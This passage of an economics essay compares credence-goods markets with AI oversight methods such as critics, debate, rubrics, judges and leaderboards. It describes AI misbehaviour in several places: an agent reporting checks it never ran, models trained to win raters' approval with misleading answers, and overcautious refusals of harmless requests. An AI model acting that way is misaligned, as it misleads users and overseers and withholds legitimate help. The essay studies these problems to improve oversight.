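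Some results point the other way. With an exact checker, rewarding the reasons was more useful than rewarding the decision alone, whereas in the laboratory perfect information about the service hardly helped. For training, the accuracy of the check seems to matter more than whether it examines the work or the result. In a control experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding true correctness produced far fewer misleading answers than rewarding raters' approval. This is good evidence for accurate rewards, but the experiment did not compare them with rewards for visible work. A proper counterpart of the 2011 experiment would train the same model on the same tasks four times, with rewards for checked steps, checked results, both or neither.

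The economic model is a better guide to what liability leaves unprotected. Sellers who had to solve the problem still overcharged for three out of four minor repairs, although this cost buyers in the laboratory little because the two prices were close. A reward for passing tests likewise does not depend on what the model claims about its work, so an agent can fix a program and still report checks that it never ran. Such a report could seriously harm a user who relies on it when deciding whether to release the program.

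## Separate diagnosis and second opinions

A mechanic who only diagnoses cars has no reason to claim that a working engine is broken, because another garage would be paid to replace it. Darby and Karni proposed this separation in 1973, in the article that introduced credence goods. Medicine already works this way where doctors write prescriptions and pharmacists sell the drugs. A buyer can also use a garage that does both, but ask another mechanic for an opinion before agreeing to the repair.

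### Paying one expert to look and another to repair

Separating diagnosis from treatment wastes work when finding the fault is most of the job. In the laboratory market, where the cheap service costs 2 and the expensive one 6, a seller who overtreats every minor problem wastes 4 on half of the buyers, an average of 2 per buyer. Separation is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 to the cost of serving each buyer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer think the added cost is likely to be low enough for prescription drugs, but not for car repairs or surgery, which would require opening up the car or the patient twice.

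The two experts also have to stay financially separate. If the garage secretly pays the diagnostician for each engine it replaces, the diagnostician again has a motive to lie. *Referrals in Healthcare Markets*, an experimental study of payments between doctors, notes that all major Western healthcare markets prohibit specialists from paying general practitioners for referrals, although such payments make the market more efficient in some theoretical models.

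Even an honest diagnostician may put little effort into the diagnosis, and equal markups don't reward that effort. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2018) look for a contract that pays for the effort when only the buyer knows whether a cheap repair worked. If the cheap repair fails, the buyer gets the expensive one later.

An obvious solution is to pay the expert less after a failure. But then the buyer also pays less, and may report a failure that never happened. With two experts, the buyer can pay the same total every time, because whatever the diagnostician loses goes to the repairer. Suppose that half of all problems are serious, that a solution is worth 10, and that a delay halves both the value of a late repair and the weight of its cost. One version of Bester and Dahm's contract then looks like this:

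| What happens | Diagnostician gets | Repairer gets | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| expensive service at once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| cheap service works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| cheap service fails, expensive one follows | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A diagnostician who prescribes without investigating earns 4 on average, whichever service they choose. One who always finds the fault earns $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 6$, minus the cost of investigating. Investigating therefore pays if it costs less than 2, which is also the most that a correct diagnosis is worth to the three of them together. With a single expert, the best contract produces a diagnosis only if it costs 0.75 or less. The buyer gains nothing at these prices, but lowering all of the diagnostician's payments by the same amount would give the buyer a share without changing anyone's incentives.

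The contract gives the repairer a reason to botch the cheap repair, because it pays 10 after a failure for work that costs 5 once the delay is counted. Bester and Dahm avoid this by assuming that the buyer can verify the treatment and hold the repairer to the prescription. They also assume that the experts cannot collude and that doing both jobs together saves nothing.

### Less overtreatment, more undertreatment

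In *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017) tested a simpler form of separation in the laboratory. When one physician both prescribed and treated, they observed a good deal of overtreatment and some undertreatment, which theory had not predicted. They then had a different physician diagnose and prescribe for free. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that overtreatment fell by 26%, undertreatment rose by 19%, and efficiency rose by an insignificant 5%. The unpaid physician had no reason to overprescribe but also no financial reason to prescribe correctly, which may explain the extra undertreatment.

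When both physicians could set their prices independently, efficiency fell because the combined price often exceeded what the treatment was worth to the patient, who then stayed away. For example, if a cure is worth 10 and each physician charges 6, each price is below the cure's value, but no patient will pay the total of 12.

Separation can also remove a reason to economize. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022), in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, studied South African doctors who charge a fixed fee that includes the medicine, so an expensive drug reduces their profit. They sent two trained actors with symptoms of viral bronchitis to each of 113 doctors, and one of the two asked for a prescription to fill elsewhere. The doctors recommended about as many drugs to the actors who asked for this as to those who didn't, but the drugs were worth 37% more, mainly because the doctors chose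 fewer generics and cheap brands.

These doctors didn't profit from the expensive drugs, but they no longer had to pay for them. Lagarde and Blaauw acknowledge other possible explanations, for example that doctors took the request as a sign that the patient wanted better medicine. They also compared separation with an unusual fixed-fee arrangement, so their results don't show that separation is worse than letting doctors profit from each drug they sell.

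### Why two opinions have to match

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, the experts have no reason to lie, because every service costs the same to perform and sells for the same price. An expert who knows what the buyer needs will say so, but it is difficult to get experts to find out.

1. The buyer visits an expert, at some cost, and sees the expert's prices.
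2. If the buyer agrees to a diagnosis, the expert decides whether to investigate, which takes effort that the buyer can't observe.
3. The expert recommends a service.
4. The buyer either buys it or visits another expert.

There are infinitely many possible services, so an expert who guesses is never right, and two guesses never match. Two matching recommendations therefore prove that both experts investigated. This test requires only comparing two answers, so a buyer who knows nothing about engines can use it.

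Suppose the right service is worth 10, each visit costs the buyer 0.5, and a share $x$ of experts investigate. A buyer who accepts the first recommendation gets the right service with probability $x$. One who waits for a match always gets it, but needs $2/x$ visits on average. Waiting is better if

$$10\,(1-x) \;>\; 0.5\left(\frac{2}{x} - 1\right)$$

At $x = 0.9$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.61, so the buyer waits for a match. At $x = 0.95$, the sides are 0.5 and 0.55, so the buyer takes the first recommendation. But if all buyers do that, experts can sell a guess as easily as a diagnosis, so they stop investigating. Full effort by every expert therefore can't be an equilibrium, because buyers would stop doing the checking that makes effort worthwhile.

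If prices are fixed and neither visits nor investigations cost too much, the model has three equilibria. In one, no expert investigates and buyers give up at once. In the other two, some experts investigate and others guess, in different proportions.

Lower prices can further weaken an expert's incentive to investigate. If investigating costs the expert 1 and a sale earns 4, investigating is worthwhile if it leads to a sale at least a quarter of the time. If competition cuts the profit on a sale to 2, it has to lead to a sale at least half the time. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find this kind of tension between price competition and effort, and show that limiting price competition would raise welfare.

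Second opinions can also give sellers a new reason to mislead. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2009 model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer in which customers can get an expert's diagnosis and then buy the recommended service from a discounter. Experts sometimes respond by recommending the cheap service whatever the customer needs, which makes the recommendation less useful to customers who take it to a discounter.

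### Second opinions in the laboratory and at the repair shop

Laboratory results on second opinions are mostly favorable. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, fixed prices so that sellers earned more from the expensive service, and found that the option of a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. When they made second opinions cheaper, buyers sought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. Efficiency rose only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits offset the savings.

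Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019), in *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, tested a simplified version of Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model. Buyers in the experiment were more likely to trade and to get the right treatment when second opinions were available, and the market became more efficient. Making searches cheaper raised efficiency further. A second opinion in their market reveals whether the experts tried, while in Mimra and colleagues' market it can reveal whether a seller lied, so the two results needn't agree.

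Field studies are less encouraging than laboratory experiments. The study of Swiss dentists found no significant effect when the patient said he was waiting for another opinion. In *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers with destroyed memory modules to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Some customers mentioned a correct diagnosis from another shop (a hardware problem), and others mentioned a wrong one (a hardware problem that was impossible to repair).

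| What the customer mentioned | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| no earlier opinion | 76% | €188.73 |
| a correct earlier opinion | 68% | €211.73 |
| a wrong earlier opinion | 79% | €242.30 |

The differences in successful repairs could be due to chance. Shops charged about 20% more on average when the customer mentioned an earlier opinion, and the increase was clearest when that opinion was wrong. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may have expected a customer on a second visit to accept any offer, or may have taken the wrong diagnosis as a sign of inexperience.

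But these customers only mentioned an earlier diagnosis. They didn't collect two offers and choose the better one, which is how second opinions help in theory. The experiment is therefore good evidence against mentioning an earlier diagnosis, but weak evidence against getting one.

Advisers may also give worse advice because they know someone else will check it. *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was poor. A weak check can therefore be worse than having no check if it makes the people being checked less careful.

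### Honest experts who diagnose badly

A second opinion is also less useful if experts often make honest mistakes. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 participants that compared sellers whose diagnosis was always right with sellers whose diagnosis was right 70% of the time. The less accurate diagnosis reduced the number of buyers who got efficient service and the number who were willing to trade.

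The cheap service cost sellers 20 and the expensive one 60. Of the buyers' problems, 40% were serious, and a seller whose cheap service failed owed the buyer 50. If diagnoses are 70% accurate, a diagnosis of "minor" is wrong 22% of the time. Supplying the cheap service after that diagnosis therefore costs the seller about 11 in expected compensation, which the expensive service avoids. So even with equal markups, a selfish seller should ignore the diagnosis and always supply the expensive service.

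Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, consider a market where some experts always diagnose correctly, others only sometimes do, and buyers can't tell them apart. An efficient outcome is always possible if experts who earn the same from either service choose the one that is best for the buyer. If experts simply follow their diagnosis instead, the weaker ones may act on findings they should ignore. In other equilibria, even the best experts ignore their diagnosis and give everyone the same treatment, so slightly better diagnoses are wasted.

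*Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) shows that when experts get better at recognizing minor problems, they may also commit fraud more often, which may cancel out the improvement even though customers can seek a second opinion.

Algorithmic decision aids could raise everyone's accuracy, but only if experts are willing to use them. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) reports an online experiment in which high-ability experts were significantly less likely than low-ability ones to pay for such an aid, apparently because going without it distinguished them from low-ability experts. Both groups bought too few aids, and the aids did not affect honesty.

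### Critics that point out errors to raters

A developer can train one model to write answers and another to find faults in them. The critic gets no reward when raters accept an answer, so training doesn't favor hiding mistakes. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who read a model's critiques of a summary found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries written to mislead. But the models seemed to have relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

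Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described a critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors had inserted bugs into programs and described them, so part of the training data contained known flaws. On errors that models had made themselves, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

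A critic doesn't have to be very good to change what a model learns. In the constructed example about the deposit, the rater spots the polished answer's error 30% of the time, and the trained policy gives the correct answer 8% of the time. Suppose a critic points out the error in a fifth of the cases that the rater would miss, and the rater always believes it. The correct answer now wins

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.552$$

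of the comparisons, and the trained policy gives it about 89% of the time. If the critic also raises a false alarm about the correct answer in another fifth of those cases, and the rater believes that as well, the figure is 72%. The false alarms do limited damage here because the rater would usually have chosen the wrong answer anyway. With raters who judge well unaided, the same false alarms would do more harm than good.

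Who scores the critiques matters as much as who scores the answers. If raters without legal training score the critiques, the critic will learn to make objections that sound convincing, and the critiques will have the same credence problem as the answers. Rewarding the critic for finding deliberately inserted errors avoids this, much as golden questions do for raters, but those errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes by itself. Like the South African doctors who no longer paid for the drugs, a critic rewarded only for finding faults loses nothing by demanding one more caveat or test, so a developer has to penalize it for false alarms.

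### Scoring guides written by experts

An expert can also decide what a good answer should contain before any model responds, and write this down as a rubric, or scoring guide. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks each answer against the relevant criteria. The physicians supply the medical judgment, so the model only has to recognize whether an answer meets their criteria.

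This kind of separation saves little work on a single question. A housing lawyer who writes a guide for the tenant's question has to work out whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and could almost as easily write the answer. Writing the guide saves work only when it is used for many answers.

The guide must also fit the case. If the lawyer forgets to include the deadline for a claim, an answer that omits it won't be marked down, and training may produce the undertreatment that the guide was supposed to prevent.

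### Debate between models

A debate gives the rater two experts with opposite interests. One model argues that the landlord may keep the deposit, and another argues that the landlord may not. Each is rewarded for convincing the rater, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a long story, while the judges saw only the debate and the debaters' quotes from the story, which a program had checked. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated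 most convincing. This made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people judged less accurately after training had made a single model more convincing.

Those judges could understand the text they lacked, whereas the tenant's rater can read the statute but may not understand how a court would apply it. A checked quotation helps less with that problem. In another 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that debate usually beat a single adviser assigned a random side. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but that comparison gave mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic.

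A 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, comes somewhat closer to judging without expertise. People assessed claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI advisers or the arguments of one. Debate improved their accuracy by 10% overall compared with the single adviser, and it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than skeptics. The gain was useful but modest, and the experiment did not use people's verdicts to train the debaters. Such training would give the debaters a chance to learn the judges' weaknesses.

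### When two models make the same mistake

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's test works because wrong opinions never match, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

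How much this matters depends on how hard the question is. Take two models that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and each question has three equally tempting wrong options, a matching answer is right in $0.49/0.52 = 94\%$ of cases. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right 60% of the time and both wrong 20% of the time, and that 60% of their joint errors match. A matching answer is then right in

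$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 83\%$$

of cases. On harder questions, where each model is right only 40% of the time, both might be right 25% of the time and both wrong 45%. At the same rate of matching errors, agreement is then right only 48% of the time. These shares are hypothetical, but they show why agreement is least informative where a rater most needs it.

Results from training suggest that a second judge model helps catch errors that exploit one judge's peculiarities, but helps much less with errors written in a style that most judges accept. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a different judge would have caught many of the wrong answers that the training judge accepted. But in Zhou's mathematics experiment, judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training.

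A judge's opinion can be more independent if it answers the question before reading someone else's argument. Zhou's judge, for example, caught nearly all wrong answers once it had to do this. A judge that reads a fluent argument first may simply repeat it, and then its approval adds little to the argument.

People are also poor at allowing for information that two opinions share. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI model's predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they were given information about the patient that the AI lacked. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image. A rater could make the same mistake by counting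 an answer's polish twice, once in their own judgment and again in an AI judge's favorable rating.

### Expert review that loosens in stages

Since expert opinions are expensive, a developer may want many at first and fewer once the system has performed well. Utah took this approach in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

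The early stages can reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. If 2% of the prescriptions are wrong, a physician who recognizes every error still has a 13% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients. If the physician recognizes only 30% of errors, like the rater in the deposit example, the chance of finding none is 55% after 100 patients and 5% after 500. Finding no errors at the first stage would therefore be weak evidence that the AI is safe, unless someone knows how many errors the physician misses.

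Patients can't fill this gap reliably, because acne that clears up doesn't prove that the cream was necessary. The pilot's physicians also see the AI's choice before they approve it, so their agreement may partly reflect its suggestion. For a small share of patients, Utah could ask the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. This would cost more than having the physician approve a finished prescription, but it would show how often the two agree independently.

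## Reputation, ratings and certification

A restaurant that waters its wine loses customers, because they can taste the difference. Suppose a seller gains $g$ by cheating once. The customer notices with probability $q$ and then never returns, which costs the seller future profits of $V$. Honesty pays if

$$qV > g$$

If $g$ is \$100 and $V$ is \$400, the seller has reason to be honest as long as customers notice more than a quarter of the time. Wine drinkers might well notice that often. But a car owner who got a needless engine may never notice, and then even a lifetime of future business gives the garage no reason to be honest. The owner may even recommend the garage, since the car runs well.

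Economic models of reputation rely on the same link between good work and what others can see of it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a 1982 model by Bengt Holmström in which employers judge a worker's unknown ability from output. The worker works hard because high output looks like ability, and works less hard the more output depends on luck. An expert whose customers can't judge the work is an extreme case, because extra care changes nothing the customers can see.

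Customers respond to the results they can see. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that customers in California's market for vehicle emission inspections were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms' failure rates across all customers also affected demand. Most owners presumably want to pass regardless of their car's emissions, so their choices may reward lenient inspectors more than accurate ones.

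### Forty garages and a loose battery cable

For a study published in 2012, the economist Henry Schneider took an old Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told the mechanics that the car sometimes didn't start, and asked for a thorough inspection. According to Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post about the study, only 27 garages told him about the cable, although his complaint pointed to it. Only 11 mentioned the coolant, although running low on it can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car didn't need, such as a new starter motor. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs in the study were unnecessary.

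Schneider also varied whether the garage could expect to see him again. On some visits he gave a nearby home address and said he was looking for a garage he could rely on, and on others he said he was moving away. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%, but he found no evidence that it improved the repairs. He argues that garages that want customers back compete on the fee because customers can easily see it.

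The study is too small to rule out a modest improvement in the repairs. If 40 visits were split evenly between the two stories, and a quarter of garages normally recommended needless work, a difference of up to about 27 percentage points could be due to chance.

There is also some evidence that reputation helps. Rasch and Waibel analyzed undercover tests of garages by the German Automobile Association and found more overcharging at garages that had little concern for their reputation or were in financial trouble, and less at garages with more competition. These are correlations, and garages that care about their reputation may differ in other ways. In the 2011 laboratory experiment, however, letting buyers recognize sellers did not reduce undertreatment in the unprotected market.

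### A mechanic who is afraid to replace engines

Concern for reputation can even make an honest expert behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a market in which the expert's wish to look good eliminates all the gains from trade.

Each customer can visit the mechanic once, with a car that is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. A good mechanic wants exactly what the customer wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. Customers can see the mechanic's past repairs but not which repairs the cars needed, and they can stay away. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying away is worth 0.

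At first, customers believe there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so every replacement in an unbroken run doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers stop coming when the probability passes two thirds, which takes eight replacements in a row. An honest mechanic has only a 1 in 256 chance of starting out with such a run, but the possibility is enough to ruin the market:

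1. Seven customers in a row have needed new engines, and so does the eighth. Replacing this engine would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic is not the bad type. A mechanic who cares enough about future customers does the tune-up.
2. The eighth customer foresees this. A good mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever the car needs. Either is right half the time, which is worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so the customer stays away.
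3. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end the business, and the mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The argument repeats all the way back to the first customer, who stays away too.

In this example, "enough" means the mechanic values the next customer at least three quarters as much as the current one. The argument also assumes that customers always return to a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, the result is a little weaker. Customers may sometimes come, but the good mechanic's average gain shrinks toward zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

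Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the features of the mechanic example that make reputation harmful. Customers must be free to stay away, and nobody can learn more about the mechanic while they do. Any behavior that would make customers want to come must also carry some risk of looking bad. There also can't be too many mechanics who would do the right repair even if it hurt their business. With the numbers above, customers would always come if more than a third of mechanics were of this kind. A small share helps only if bad mechanics are much rarer still.

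Customers with short memories don't solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that if customers see only a few recent repairs, they never learn enough to change their decision, so reputation neither harms nor helps them. If they see a longer stretch, the mechanic is again tempted to make the wrong repair. Ely and Välimäki find that the problem can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A taxi company with a hundred cars, for example, might keep using a mechanic after a run of engine replacements because it would benefit from finding out whether the mechanic is honest.

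The theory has little support in the laboratory. In a 2010 experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin, participants met a series of experts, only some of whom shared their customers' interests. The benefits of a visible track record were generally smaller than predicted, and there was hardly any sign of harm. Experts earned more with a track record even where the theory predicted it would hurt them.

### Cheap prices buy back lost customers

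Price competition is a more ordinary threat to reputation. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) used the costs and values of the 2011 experiment, without liability or verifiability. Sellers set their own prices in some markets. In others, the researchers fixed prices at 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one during the first nine of 16 rounds. Buyers saw either their own history with each seller or every buyer's history. They could detect undertreatment but not overcharging.

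| First nine rounds | Serious problems undertreated | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| fixed prices, own history | 31% | 71% |
| fixed prices, everyone's history | 24% | 41% |
| price competition, own history | 58% | 78% |
| price competition, everyone's history | 63% | 87% |

The seller's profit per visit helps explain the difference in undertreatment. Undertreating a serious problem always saves the seller 4. At a price of 8, a seller who solves every problem and always charges the higher price earns an average of 4 per visit, so losing a customer for one round cancels the saving. If competition pushes the price down to 5, the seller earns an average of 1 per visit, and it takes four lost rounds to cancel the saving.

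Sellers who competed on price could also win customers back by lowering their prices. They asked an average of 7.30 for the expensive service before their first undertreatment and 6.04 afterward. Buyers returned to sellers who had undertreated them more often than they did under fixed prices. Under fixed prices, undertreatment rose to 87% in the last seven rounds, when the researchers had lowered the prices and sellers had little future business to protect.

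Showing buyers everyone's history had no statistically significant effect on undertreatment under either pricing rule. With fixed prices, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 73% to 96% and seemed to reduce overcharging. But that improvement disappeared when Mimra and colleagues lowered the fixed prices to 3 and 7, which halved the seller's profit on honest work.

### Could bad reputation explain overcautious models?

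Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests or refer people to a professional when they could have answered. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. To someone who sees only a screenshot, a correct answer may look like help with an overdose. A developer who fears such screenshots might train the model to refuse, much as the good mechanic avoids an engine replacement that the car needs, because the public, like the mechanic's customers, can't see what was needed.

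This is conjecture, and the comparison has weaknesses. The mechanic's customers can't tell that a tune-up was the wrong repair, but the nurse notices a refusal at once. A referral fits better, because a tenant told to see a lawyer may not know that the question had a settled answer. Another weakness is that the developer, not the model, has a reputation to protect. Nothing in preference training requires the model to care about its future customers.

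A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve reputation, is that graders penalize answers that look dangerous and overlook what users lose when a model refuses, so training favors refusals. Yue and Vance's strict judge made a model stop naming capitals it knew, though nobody's reputation was at stake. To test the reputation account, researchers would have to check whether developers choose more cautious training when the public can trace answers to them and the risk of real harm stays the same.

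### Rankings built from users' votes

Public rankings help form models' reputations. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, asks users to vote for one of two models' answers before it shows them the models' names. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

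Anonymity prevents users from voting for a famous name. It doesn't help them judge an answer they can't check. Suppose that on legal questions, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 60%, independently of each other, but B writes more attractively. If just one answer is wrong, 30% of voters spot the error and choose the right answer. In all other cases, B wins 60% of the votes for its style. Model A then wins

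$$0.32 \times 0.58 + 0.12 \times 0.28 + 0.56 \times 0.4 \approx 44\%$$

of the comparisons. The three terms cover the cases where only A is right, where only B is right, and where both are right or both wrong. The more accurate model ends up about 40 points behind.

In 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style. They extended the statistical model so that a vote could depend on differences in length and formatting as well as on the models' strength:

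$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists countable features of its answer (such as the number of words, headings and bold phrases), and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature affects votes. The corrected ranking uses only $\theta$. Length had by far the largest effect, and some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking. The operators made the corrected version their default in 2025.

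A perfect correction would put model A ahead in the example, with 53% of the votes and a lead of about 21 points. Voters who spotted every error would give it 60% and a lead of about 70 points. The correction removes the reward for style, but voters still lack the legal knowledge to spot every error. It also covers only features that a program can count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters also favored agreement with the user, which is harder to count.

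*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, criticized how the operators ran the ranking. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete there. Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers had tested many private versions of a model before releasing one, and counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Developers can train on this data, and in one of the paper's experiments, doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark.

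The operators replied that any developer could submit private versions, and that the public ranking showed only the score of the released model, so nobody could simply publish their luckiest result. They also objected that the gain from training was measured on a benchmark scored by an AI judge, not by Arena's voters.

The reply is fairly convincing about luck. After 3,000 votes in close contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would therefore look about 13 points better than it is, and this advantage would fade as new votes came in after the release. But if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, the advantage is permanent. For questions that voters can't judge, testing 27 versions is then a way to find the one that pleases them most, which may not be the most accurate.

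In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The version that the public could download ranked around 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it shortly afterward. The operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the first version was customized, and they tightened their rules.

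By early 2026 the site had become a company called Arena, valued at \$1.7 billion, which sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. It publishes separate rankings for different kinds of work, including one limited to prompts that appear to come from experts. This limit should help, since someone who can write an expert's question is more likely to recognize a bad answer, though even experts often ask because they don't know the answer. Selling evaluations also gives Arena a reason to keep developers happy, although a ranking that nobody trusted would be of little use to them.

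Having more models to choose from doesn't make up for uninformative votes. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) studies sellers who compete on quality at a fixed price while buyers see only a noisy signal of that quality. Additional sellers raise quality, or at least make buyers more willing to trust, if the signal is good enough, but if it is too noisy, buyers don't buy, however many sellers there are. Even the noisy signals in this model are better on average for better products, which may not be true of votes on legal answers.

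### Certificates that few people can read

An outside auditor can avoid the voters' problem by knowing the right answer in advance. Automobile clubs in Germany and Canada do this when they send prepared cars to garages. Mimra and colleagues report that the German club found about 5% of the garages it tested charged for repairs they hadn't made. An auditor could likewise test language models with legal questions that lawyers have already settled, as long as the models can't distinguish them from ordinary questions, just as raters must not be able to recognize golden questions.

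The results then have to reach users in a form they understand. *AI as a Credence Good (2026)* presents a theoretical model of this problem in which two companies each choose to offer a low-quality or a high-quality AI model. Users can see price and speed but can't fully verify reliability, even after using the AI model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to run. Its provider can buy a credible certificate, which only some users can interpret.

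The main result is that, under some conditions, the only equilibrium is a quality trap in which both companies offer the low-quality model, although society would be better off if one offered the better model.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the better model would save each of 1,000 users \$5 a month in errors but cost \$2 more per user to run. If everyone used it, the gain would be \$3,000 a month. A certificate costs \$600 a month, and users who don't understand it choose the faster, cheaper model. If 15% of users understand it, the provider can earn at most $150 \times 3 = 450$ dollars a month from them, so it doesn't buy the certificate or offer the better model. The provider can break even if 20% of users understand the certificate, and if 50% do, it can earn up to \$900 a month after paying for the certificate.

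*AI as a Credence Good* stresses that the remedies work in different ways. A standardized certificate increases the share of users who can reward quality. A minimum standard raises quality directly, but in the example it would also take the faster model away from people who only want help with a birthday poem. Liability changes the companies' costs, so it can work even if no user understands the certificate. If providers had to compensate users for the \$5 of avoidable errors, the better model would be cheaper to offer. For this to work, users would have to prove at least 40% of those errors, because below that the expected compensation is less than the extra \$2 in running costs.

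The model covers a single period, so companies can't build up a reputation, and it assumes that certificates are truthful. Neither the trap nor the remedies have been measured in a real market. Auditors may also have something to gain from a good result. Deck and Tracy examine a similar conflict in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable. They warn that mandatory disclosure of such conflicts can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

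A certificate also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more flattering, people already used and trusted the model, and a certificate for the earlier version would not have covered the change. An auditor would have to repeat the tests after every significant update. This makes certification more expensive, so a larger share of users must understand the certificate before a provider will pay for one.

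## Experts with honest motives, human and machine

In the 2011 experiment, about a quarter of the sellers in the unprotected market were always honest, although cheating paid better. Liability, ratings and certificates are meant to make honesty profitable, but these sellers were honest without that incentive. A developer who can shape a model's goals might hope to produce an expert like them.

### Sellers who care what the buyer earns

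In that experiment, markets where buyers could verify the service did much worse than theory predicts, and markets without any protection did better than predicted. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2017) explains both results by differences in sellers' motives.

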